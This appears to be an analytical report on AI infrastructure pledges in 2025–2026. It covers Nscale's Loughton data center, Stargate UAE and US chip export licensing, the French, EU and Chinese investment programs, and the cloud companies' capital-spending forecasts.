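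On October 18, 2026, the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had withdrawn from Loughton, and Microsoft confirmed it the next day. Microsoft was the site's only publicly announced customer, according to Collins (2026) in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*. Microsoft gave no public reason, saying only that the decision "relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to Nscale. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) reported that Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said its other contracts were unaffected.

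Microsoft had agreed to lease computing at Loughton, so its commitment was firmer than OpenAI's. The terms of the lease are not public, but a tenant can usually leave if the landlord will deliver years late. Microsoft's departure is therefore weak evidence about its demand for computing. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* reported that Microsoft still had an agreement with Nscale for more than 66,000 newer GPUs in Portugal and a letter of intent for up to 1.35 GW in West Virginia. That maximum is 15 times Loughton's full capacity of 90 MW.

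No one can tell how much of the £31 billion package Britain has lost. Microsoft had said its $30 billion would help build the supercomputer, but it never divided the money among sites, so it could spend the same amount elsewhere in Britain and still meet its pledge. Nscale had also counted Loughton toward its $2.5 billion plan. The £2 billion project therefore counted toward both companies' announced totals, and neither company has to lower its total because of the delay.

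Nscale suffered more visibly. It had filed for a U.S. stock market listing in September, reporting contracts worth more than $103 billion. Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for about 85% of them, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). Nscale's main Norwegian site was also six months late, with only 6.4 MW running at a data center planned for 30 MW.

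On November 10, Coglianese (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that Nscale might postpone its listing (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*). By December 4, Nscale had put the listing off until 2027, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (*英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年*, 2026). The reasons given were construction problems in Britain and Norway and investors' changing confidence in AI infrastructure. Nscale still needs to raise at least $30 billion to complete its work for Anthropic.

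### What is going ahead

Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. It has held talks with Bloom Energy, which is to supply fuel cells to Oracle's New Mexico campus. Fuel cells could avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they would need a gas supply, and Nscale would still have to find a customer to replace Microsoft.

A smaller Nscale project with Nvidia and the telecom company BT is proceeding and will provide up to 14 MW at three existing BT sites. At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, that is enough for nearly 7,000 GPUs, close to the number in Stargate UK's first phase but less than a quarter of the 31,000 that OpenAI said it might eventually use. Using existing buildings that already have power is probably the fastest way to add AI computing in Britain.

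In April 2026, Cobalt Park was in talks with several other possible customers about its space. After OpenAI's pause, a spokesperson for the regional authority said the North East was "open for business", according to Prolific North's *There is still a strong plan for the AI Growth Zone*.

The largest project still going ahead in the region is Blackstone's at Cambois. Data Centre Review's *QTS reaffirms commitment to North East AI Growth Zone* reported that QTS, Blackstone's data-center company, has begun preparing the site and plans to invest up to £10 billion. If QTS builds all ten planned data centers, the campus would have about 720 MW, more than 40 times what Stargate UK's first phase would have needed. In September 2025 the regional authority expected the campus to open in 2028.

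## The United Arab Emirates: a data-center campus tied to chip export licenses

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has land, money and energy, but it cannot import the most advanced American AI chips without Washington's permission. On May 15, 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two governments announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. The campus would cover 10 square miles, and its computing capacity would be "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

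A week later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster of data centers inside the campus. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI said it expected 200 MW of the cluster to go live in 2026 but gave no date for the rest, so only 4% of the campus's announced 5 GW had an expected opening date.

G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus through its subsidiary Khazna. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so its commitments are close to state commitments. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, using Nvidia chips and Cisco networking and security, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* concludes that G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. It estimates that the full gigawatt will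 cost $37.9 billion, while Reuters has reported $30 billion.

### Chips in exchange for investment

The United States has restricted shipments of advanced chips to the Gulf since 2023 because officials feared that China would obtain them. The Biden administration slowed licensing and drew up limits on chip purchases by many countries, including the UAE. The Trump administration dropped those limits and negotiated directly. Under a preliminary agreement that Reuters described in Malay Mail (2025), the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centers in the UAE would get the rest.

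At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, 500,000 GPUs need about 1 GW, so the full allowance would fill the campus in about five years. G42's share was much smaller. It could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE alone to hold the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, so G42 would have needed further approvals, or chips that Oracle or another American company was allowed to import.

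In return the UAE was to invest in American data centers, but accounts of this condition differ. Under the Reuters draft, G42 would build a similar facility in the United States for each one in the UAE. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it put into the Abu Dhabi project. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), the UAE's investment would match the value of the chips it received.

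By Epoch AI's figures, matching the full cost of a gigawatt of data-center capacity in Abu Dhabi would take about $38 billion. Matching only the servers and networking would take $26 billion, and matching only the chips would take less.

Some of the matching money might also have gone to the United States without the chip agreement. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX was one of Stargate's first four investors in January 2025, four months before the agreement. OpenAI then presented Emirati investment in the American Stargate sites as the other half of the Abu Dhabi deal. A dollar from MGX could therefore count toward Stargate's $500 billion, the matching condition and the UAE's national pledge.

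### Permission in stages

| Date | What Washington allowed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | Nvidia chips for American companies operating in the UAE, including Microsoft and Oracle | Security safeguards for Microsoft; Emirati investment plans under the May agreement |
| November 2025 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42 | Security and reporting requirements |
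| July 2026 | License-free chips for the UAE government, listed American AI companies and two Emirati AI companies | The two Emirati companies must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or reapply |

The first licenses came more than three months after the announcement, which frustrated some Emirati officials. A U.S. official told Bloomberg that the October approvals followed "concrete plans" for a matching amount of Emirati investment, but would not give the value of the chips or the investment. Microsoft's licenses covered more than 60,000 chips and were part of its own $15.2 billion plan for the UAE, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

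G42 had to wait until November 19 for its chip allowance. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gave the same allowance to Humain, a Saudi AI company. The Emirati ambassador in Washington welcomed the decision in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025), which also listed Emirati investments in American data centers, energy and chip factories.

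The G42 license covered too few chips to fill the 200 MW first phase of Stargate UAE. At Abilene's ratio of power to GPUs, 35,000 GPUs would use about 70 MW. If the department was counting superchips with two GPUs each, they would use about 145 MW.

The July 2026 rule removed that limit for approved buyers. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Commerce Department still requires a license unless the company receiving the chips and every end user are on its approved list. MGX is not exempt, but the department intends to review applications involving it favorably. The department justified the change partly by the UAE's help in the war with Iran, so the Emiratis had offered more than investment.

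### The $1.4 trillion pledge

In early 2025, before the campus deal, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, or $140 billion a year. The pledge covers energy, manufacturing and other industries as well as AI, and by October 2025 the UAE had not divided it into specific projects.

Emirati officials say they are ahead of schedule. In June 2026 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who leads the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, said the country was "exceeding commitments" made a year earlier, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE, US deepen investment in key sectors* (2026). In an October letter, Al Otaiba put Emirati spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead* (2026) reported that he neither disclosed the targets nor showed how the projects in his letter added up to that amount.

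His claim could be true. At an even pace, the total would have reached about $210 billion in the first year and a half. But "spending" might include ordinary purchases from American companies, and at least one item in the letter was still a plan. Equatys, a satellite joint venture with the American firm Viasat, could receive up to $1 billion from both partners once they form it.

The pledge is easy to confuse with the $1 trillion in US investments that the UAE was promoting in New York that November, as reported in *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The Commerce Department had used a similar figure in July for the value of Emirati investment in the United States. The total appears to describe what Emirati investors already own, much of it presumably bought before 2025, so it cannot show that 70% of the pledge is complete.

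### What Khazna has built

On December 8, 2026, nineteen months after the campus was announced, Khazna said it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the buildings were only then entering commissioning, the stage in which engineers test the power, cooling and equipment before customers can use a data center.

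Al Mubarak had said a year earlier that the 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Khazna missed that date by at least two months, though OpenAI's looser target of 2026 was still just possible. The delay is short compared with Project Jupiter's in New Mexico, and Khazna was building during a war.

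The Emirati government was further off in its June 2026 statement, when it promised a first phase of 500 MW by the end of the year. The finished buildings can hold only 200 MW. Khazna was also about to deliver a 100 MW data center in Ajman, another emirate, but that would bring the total to only 300 MW.

The rest of Stargate UAE will probably take until at least the second half of 2028. In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI's central estimate is earlier, January 2028, but it assumed that work on eight more buildings would begin around December 2025. A year later, Khazna was only starting to mobilize for the next phase. The first two buildings took about 18 months from land clearing to completion. If Khazna began all eight now, at that pace it would finish them in mid-2028 and still have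 to commission them.

### How the war changed the plan

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also attacked.

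Work on the campus continued during the war, with measures to protect the workers, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). But a Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), found that the UAE would probably spread the 5 GW across the country instead of putting it all on one campus. The first phase would stay where it was, with some added protection. Planners were also considering drone and missile interceptors, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data.

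G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. That may well be true of the first 200 MW. For the 4 GW outside Stargate UAE, the government could keep the headline figure but build something quite different from the campus it announced.

Spreading out the data centers would make it harder for one attack to disable most of the country's computing. It would probably also cost more, since each site would need its own defenses, backup power and grid connection. At full capacity, the campus could need power equal to as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

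### The dispute over sending chips to the Gulf

Supporters argue that if the United States does not sell chips to the Gulf, China eventually will. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" and that Biden's restrictions had pushed countries toward China. He also said American cloud companies would own and operate most of the advanced chips in the UAE. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and as a precedent for future AI agreements.

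The evidence of Chinese competition in 2025 was weak. Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, had offered Emirati customers a few thousand older chips and remote access to better ones in China, but few accepted. Sacks took this as a reason to move quickly. Other officials in the administration thought it showed that Huawei could not supply much, which would have given Washington time to ask for more.

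Those officials also thought the United States had given away too much for what it got in return on China. At one point it had planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year, and it raised this to 500,000. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, but some of what supporters credit to the 2025 deal came before it. During the Biden administration, G42 had already promised to unwind its ties with Huawei as part of a partnership with Microsoft.

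Critics worry most about diversion. Smuggling chips out of a guarded data center would be difficult to hide, because inspectors can count them. A Chinese company could more easily rent computing through an intermediary. The two governments promised to check customers' identities more strictly, but some U.S. officials thought the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions. The later licenses and the July rule added some such conditions. Approved buyers still need permission for uses and users that the department restricts separately.

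The other objection is that the United States should not put so much computing abroad. Its strength depends on what limits construction at home. If chips are scarce, every chip in Abu Dhabi is one fewer for American data centers. If American sites are waiting for power, as in New Mexico, the chips could be useful sooner in the Gulf. The war has strengthened the critics' case, since an American site would not be within range of Iranian drones.

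### Whether the stages made either side's promise firmer

Trading in stages limits what each side can lose. Suppose the UAE agrees to invest $20 billion in the United States in exchange for $20 billion of chips. If it invests everything first, Washington could keep the money and withhold the chips. If they trade $2 billion at a time, a side that cheats gains at most $2 billion and loses the rest of the deal. This should make small promises more reliable, provided both governments can check each installment.

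It probably did so on the Emirati side. American officials could hold back licenses until they saw investment plans, although a plan is weaker than money spent. Khazna also began clearing land in June 2025, before Washington had issued any licenses. By Epoch AI's cost model, the two buildings and their power and cooling would cost about $2.4 billion, excluding servers and networking. They would be worth far less without advanced chips, so building them was a costly signal that the UAE meant to go ahead. But the stages did little to support the $1.4 trillion pledge, because even an investment matching the full cost of Stargate UAE would be less than 3% of it.

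The American commitment became firmer in July 2026, when the Commerce Department stopped requiring approved buyers to ask for each license. But the department skipped the usual public comment period and could presumably reverse the change just as quickly. Washington also gave up some of its leverage, because it can no longer delay an approved buyer's next license until the UAE makes its next investment.

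The rule kept an April 2027 deadline for the two Emirati AI companies, one of which is very likely G42. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define what it means to "become US companies". Most of the chips for the remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE will have to arrive after the deadline. To own them, G42 will need to meet that undefined condition or persuade the Commerce Department to approve it again.

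## How France, the European Union and China responded to Stargate

Within five weeks of the Stargate announcement of January 21, 2025, France, the European Commission, the state-owned Bank of China and the Chinese technology company Alibaba each announced AI investment of more than $50 billion. Journalists presented some of these programs as answers to Stargate. Capacity Media published *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*, and TechPowerUp titled its article on the Bank of China's plan *The Empire Strikes Back* (2025). China had set up a smaller state AI fund four days before the Stargate announcement.

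| Program | Announced in 2025 | Headline figure | Who would provide the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's state AI fund | January 17 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | State investment funds |
| Bank of China's AI plan | By January 26 | 1 trillion yuan ($137.5 billion) over five years | The bank, through loans, insurance and other services |
| France's AI investments | February 9 | €109 billion ($112 billion) | Mostly private and foreign investors |
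| The EU's InvestAI | February 11 | €200 billion ($206 billion) | Three quarters private |
| Alibaba's spending plan | February 24 | 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) over three years | Alibaba |

### What would count as evidence of a response

The dates alone are weak evidence that Stargate caused any of this, because programs of this size usually take months to prepare. A government that announced AI spending in February could have been reacting to Stargate, to the Chinese company DeepSeek or to neither. DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, on January 20, the day before the Stargate announcement. DeepSeek charged 3% of what OpenAI did for its premium service, according to Wccftech's *As DeepSeek Rocks the Western Tech Moat, China Pledges 1 Trillion Yuan*.

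The evidence that a program was a response to Stargate is stronger if officials gave Stargate as a reason, if they had no similar plan beforehand, and if the program brought in additional investment. A program can meet the first condition and fail the others. Suppose a government was going to announce €60 billion of investment at a summit, and after Stargate it added €49 billion of projects that companies had already planned. Stargate would have changed the announcement without adding any data centers. If Stargate had instead led a foreign fund to invest another €20 billion, the announced total would have grown by less, but more would get built.

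### France's €109 billion

President Emmanuel Macron announced the €109 billion on the eve of an AI summit in Paris. He presented it as France's equivalent of Stargate relative to population and said it was "at the right scale" next to the American announcements. His comparison was sound, since the French total comes to about $1,650 per person and Stargate's $500 billion to about $1,470.

But Stargate is only one American project. The Paris research group Groupe d'études géopolitiques argued in *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025) that France should aim for a tenth of American AI computing capacity, in line with the relative size of its economy. It estimated that this would mean 5 to 6 GW by 2028 and cost €200 billion to €250 billion, roughly twice what Macron had announced.

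Stargate probably influenced how Macron described the total more than it influenced the investments themselves. France had known since November 2023 that it would host the summit, and in 2024 it secured data-center pledges from Amazon and Microsoft at Choose France, its annual event for foreign investors. The Canadian investment firm Brookfield pledged €20 billion by 2030, and Free Malaysia Today's *Canada’s Brookfield to pour €20bil into French AI infrastructure* (2025) reported that Brookfield's chief executive had signed the deal with Macron in January. The two sides could hardly have started and finished negotiating it in the ten days between Stargate's announcement and the end of that month.

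The largest backer was the United Arab Emirates, which was to provide €30 billion to €50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). The developer Fluidstack, later Anthropic's partner in the United States, planned a €10 billion site, and the French telecom company Iliad promised €3 billion. Together with Brookfield's €20 billion, these commitments total €63 billion to €83 billion, depending on the Emirati share.

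The Abu Dhabi fund MGX is backing both Stargate and the largest French campus, so it did not treat France and the United States as rivals it had to choose between.

The French government also announced some of the money twice. In May 2025 its enterprise directorate highlighted €20.8 billion of investment, but most of this was Brookfield's €20 billion, already announced in February, according to ActuIA's *SoftBank in France* (2026).

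### What France had to show by late 2026

In January 2026 France's digital ministry reported that data-center developers were seeking 28.6 GW of grid power. About a fifth of this, 5.8 GW, had both a site and a commitment to connect it (Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, *Rencontres des Centres de données*, 2026). The ministry had identified 63 suitable sites, and developers had secured 26 of them. These figures include projects outside the €109 billion. The table lists the main large sites.

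| Site | Developer or backers | Planned power | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju, near Paris | MGX, Bpifrance (the state investment bank), Mistral, Nvidia | 1.4 GW | Grid contract and first building permit; work due to start in September 2026 |
| Bosquel | Fluidstack, then SoftBank and Sesterce | 1 GW | New developer chosen in May 2026 |
| Cambrai | Data4, a Brookfield company | Up to 1 GW | Planned |
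| Escaudain | Data4 | 700 MW | Feasibility studies finished by June 2026 |
| Bouchain | SoftBank | 400 MW | Preferred bidder chosen |

The €50 billion Fouju campus, next to a village of 650 people, is the most advanced project. Its developers signed a fast-track grid contract in January 2026, then obtained environmental permits in July and a building permit for the first phase on August 28, according to *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux. The first three data centers should open in early 2028.

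Permission for Fouju therefore took about 18 months from the Paris summit. The day before the project got its building permit, *Deux ans et demi pour autoriser un data center IA en France* (Lellouche, 2026) reported a complaint by Iliad's head that authorizing an AI data center takes two and a half years. If that is right, Fouju was fast by French standards. The government's help probably saved time, though few projects will have a president's backing.

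Fouju's backers have begun to sign contracts, but the known ones are small compared with what was announced. The construction company Eiffage is to build the substation and shared infrastructure for just over €120 million, according to Clemessy's *Campus AI* (2026). That is about 0.2% of the announced €50 billion. Mistral, the French AI company and one of the backers, has secured up to 200 MW of computing capacity, about a seventh of what the substation could supply.

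Opponents could still slow the project. They have filed six legal challenges, according to Blot's *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* reports that the regional environment authority called the campus's scale "extraordinary" and that a local environmental group objects to its 613 backup generators. The mayor supports the campus, which he expects to bring in millions of euros a year for a village with an annual budget of €650,000.

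Bosquel had a much more ambitious schedule. In February 2025 Fluidstack signed a memorandum of understanding, a kind of letter of intent, for a 1 GW site there with nearly 500,000 chips, due to start operating in 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *GPU cloud provider Fluidstack signs MoU for 1GW AI supercomputer in France*. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the headline figure of €10 billion would have covered only about a quarter of the site's cost, so it probably excluded the chips.

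In March 2026 Fluidstack, a developer with limited staff and money, withdrew from Bosquel and from a second French project linked to Mistral after winning larger contracts in the United States (The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026)). This is the clearest case of American spending affecting a French project, and it reduced investment in France.

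France quickly found a replacement in SoftBank, one of Stargate's founders. On May 30 SoftBank Group (2026) announced a commitment of up to €75 billion for 5 GW in France, starting with €45 billion for 3.1 GW in the north. Katanich (2026) reported that this would be Europe's largest data-center project. SoftBank Group (2026) announced the same day that its joint venture with the cloud company Sesterce had taken over the Bosquel site. The French power company EDF has chosen SoftBank as preferred bidder for the old power station at Bouchain. The pledge is €15 billion (about $17 billion) per gigawatt, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for a fully equipped site, so SoftBank's customers would presumably have to buy most of the chips.

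Brookfield's projects have moved more slowly. DC Byte, a data-center research firm, expected work at Cambrai to begin by early 2026. ActuIA found no publicly documented construction at Brookfield's French sites by June 1, however, and Data Center Map's *DATA4 Cambrai* lists the site as planned. On June 12 Data4 (2026) launched a €5 billion campus at Escaudain. It said feasibility studies had confirmed "all conditions are in place" but did not mention a building permit.

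By contrast, ActuIA found that most of what Amazon and Microsoft pledged in 2024 was already under construction or operating. Both companies were expanding cloud businesses that already had customers, while Data4 has to find tenants.

### The European Union's €200 billion

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI at the Paris summit, two days after Macron's figure became public. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes it as an initiative "to mobilise" the money, which means attracting outside investment as well as spending public funds. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion through an industry initiative, and von der Leyen said the Commission would add €50 billion. At most a quarter of the total was therefore public money, and the Commission planned to take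 its first contributions from existing EU programs.

Von der Leyen set aside €20 billion of the total for "AI gigafactories", very large sites for training AI models. The EU planned four, each with around 100,000 of the latest chips, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025). Together they would have about 400,000 chips, as many as OpenAI's eight buildings at Abilene. If they used as much power per chip as Abilene, they would cost about $31 billion to build and equip at Epoch AI's costs, about 50% more than the €20 billion.

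The gigafactories expanded a program that predates Stargate. In December 2024 the EU had chosen the first seven sites for its "AI factories", which have about a quarter as many chips as the gigafactories. Von der Leyen's stated reason was also more general than Macron's. Agence Europe's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative* quotes her as saying, "We want Europe to be one of the leading AI continents". Stargate may well have encouraged her to announce a larger total, and adding the industry pledges to the Commission's own money was an easy way to do so.

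Choosing the sites has taken much longer than announcing them. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, for 60 possible sites in 16 countries, but these bound neither the bidders nor the Commission. The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* says the €20 billion "will be mobilised" for several sites, through what it calls the world's largest public-private partnership of its kind. The sum is therefore a fundraising target, which the Commission can reach only if companies invest their own money.

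### China's three programs

The Bank of China, a large state-owned commercial bank and not the country's central bank, planned to offer AI companies at least 1 trillion yuan of "special comprehensive financial support" over five years. According to ForkLog's *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race*, the bank would support the construction of computing centers, provide property insurance and help technology companies raise money on capital markets. Most of this is ordinary banking. Borrowers have to repay loans, and an insurer pays only if something goes wrong, so the trillion yuan is not comparable to Stargate's promise to build $500 billion of data centers.

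The bank has since used the same format for biomedicine, pledging in May 2026 at least 1 trillion yuan of "comprehensive financial support" over five years, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). In August 2025 its Guangxi branch offered local AI companies 30 billion yuan (GMT8 Press' *The Bank of China announced the Action Plan to Support the Development* (2025)), which is probably part of the 1 trillion yuan national AI plan. The AI plan therefore looks like the bank's standard way to support industries the government favors. The bank might have brought the announcement forward because of Stargate, but it is unlikely to have designed the plan in under a week.

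China set up its state AI fund before Stargate was announced in January 2025, so the fund cannot have been a response to it. A better explanation is that the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which gave the Chinese government a strong reason to finance domestic suppliers.

Alibaba's plan is the most substantial of the three. The company promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. Investors can check the plan against its quarterly reports. DeepSeek's success probably mattered more to Alibaba than Stargate did, because it showed that Chinese models could compete and that customers would need somewhere to run them. Alibaba also had popular models of its own and a cloud business to sell them through.

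### How much computing China has

Headline dollar figures make China look closer to the United States than it is. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders acknowledged the gap in January 2026.

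The gap is even wider between individual sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 8% of Abilene's. Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023, fifteen months before Stargate was announced, so Horinger is not a response to it either.

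Electricity explains only part of the difference. Horinger has 170 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing, because Huawei's chips do much less work for the same electricity. Horinger's computing also costs more. Its estimated cost of $6.4 billion comes to about $79,000 for each H100-equivalent, compared with roughly $30,000 at Abilene. Even if Chinese companies spent all of the Bank of China's trillion yuan on data centers like Horinger, they would get only about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than twice Abilene's computing.

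China has far larger plans. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, found in May that operating projects in Inner Mongolia accounted for 7.46% of the region's planned investment in computing. Trivium doubts that the plan assumes access to Nvidia's chips, so the remaining projects depend on how fast Chinese factories can make chips. The central government has repeatedly warned local officials against building too many low-quality data centers.

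### Whether announcements feed an arms race

The argument is that these announcements feed an arms race because governments base their own targets on their rivals' headline figures. The French researchers' target works this way. If France aims for a tenth of American capacity, every additional 10 GW the United States seems likely to build adds 1 GW to the French target, at a cost of about €40 billion. If the United States then builds only half of that 10 GW, the French target will be 0.5 GW too high. American companies can also cite foreign plans when they ask Washington for faster permits or subsidies. Such a race can develop even if no one lies and each government believes it is only keeping up.

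There is some evidence that Stargate prompted the French, EU and Chinese programs, but it is mostly evidence about what leaders say. Macron publicly compared his investment total with Stargate's, and Buffard and Rochegonde (2025), of the French research institute Ifri, took the two announcements together as a sign that data centers of up to 5 GW were coming. No French or EU project has been documented as originating in Stargate. The Chinese programs that most resembled a response were either already in place or very different in kind.

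The main counterargument is that chip and power supplies determine how fast data centers get built, regardless of what is announced. In China, the shortage is in chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. More bank funding can do little about this shortage in the short run.

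Power and permits constrain data-center construction in France. Even the sites the government calls "fast track" need three to four years for a large grid connection. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes global supply bottlenecks tightening as spending rises. When equipment is scarce, a government that announces more data centers may only raise prices or draw a developer away from another country, as American customers drew Fluidstack away from France.

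The reply is convincing about the next two or three years but less so about the longer term, because governments can loosen these limits. France negotiated fast-track grid contracts, and China is paying to expand domestic chip and memory production. A government that believes it is falling behind has more reason to take such steps. So the announcements may matter most through the policies they encourage, even if the projects are late or never open.

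American export policy could change China's position much faster than any investment program. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide roughly 37 times Horinger's present capacity. The think tank uses this to argue for keeping the export controls.

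## The large cloud companies' spending forecasts and how rivals reacted

Much of the computing that France and China hope to match belongs to four American companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Meta builds data centers mainly for its own services, but analysts usually group it with the other three. The four companies' annual capital spending forecasts have a better record than most pledges companies made to governments. In 2025 the four generally spent more than they had forecast.

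### The 2025 forecasts and what the companies spent

| Company | Forecast in early 2025 | Actual spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (year to June 2025) | $80 billion | About $88 billion with finance leases, $64.6 billion without | 10% above or 19% below |
| Alphabet | $75 billion | $91.4 billion | 22% above |
| Meta | $60 billion to $65 billion | $72.2 billion | 11% above the top of the range |
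| Amazon | About $100 billion | $128.3 billion | 28% above |

Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $292 billion, about 23% more than their early forecasts, which were therefore reliable only as minimums. The companies raised their forecasts during the year. By October, Meta expected to spend $70 billion to $72 billion, and Amazon's estimate had reached $125 billion, according to GeekWire.

Microsoft probably met its $80 billion forecast if finance leases count as spending and missed it if they do not. These are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases made with borrowed money, and only the higher spending figure includes them. The forecast was for AI data centers, CFO Dive reported, while the spending figures cover everything the company built or bought.

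The other companies' totals also include more than AI. Amazon attributed its 2026 forecast to robotics and satellites as well as AI and chips, and it builds warehouses too. In the third quarter of 2026, its cloud business made up $51.1 billion (65%) of its $78.7 billion in capital spending. Most of Alphabet's capital spending goes to servers and data centers, but these also run its search engine and YouTube.

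### The 2026 forecasts and their revisions

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked how the forecasts for 2026 changed over the year.

| Company | Start of 2026 | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion | $130 billion to $145 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |
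| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720 billion to $745 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion |

The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. To reach the total of their October forecasts, they need to spend $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as the $210 billion they spent in the third. But to meet their own forecasts, Meta would have to spend at least $49 billion, 41% more than in the third quarter, and Alphabet at least $63 billion, 23% more. Either could miss its forecast even if the four together reach the total.

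Microsoft's forecast has fallen twice since April, when it was $190 billion. In July, an accounting change lowered it by $15 billion, but the company's building plans stayed the same. Rivkin's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT:NASDAQ)* reported that Microsoft now assumes its buildings will last 25 years instead of 15. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the change would turn more of its future data-center leases into operating leases, which Microsoft does not count as capital spending.

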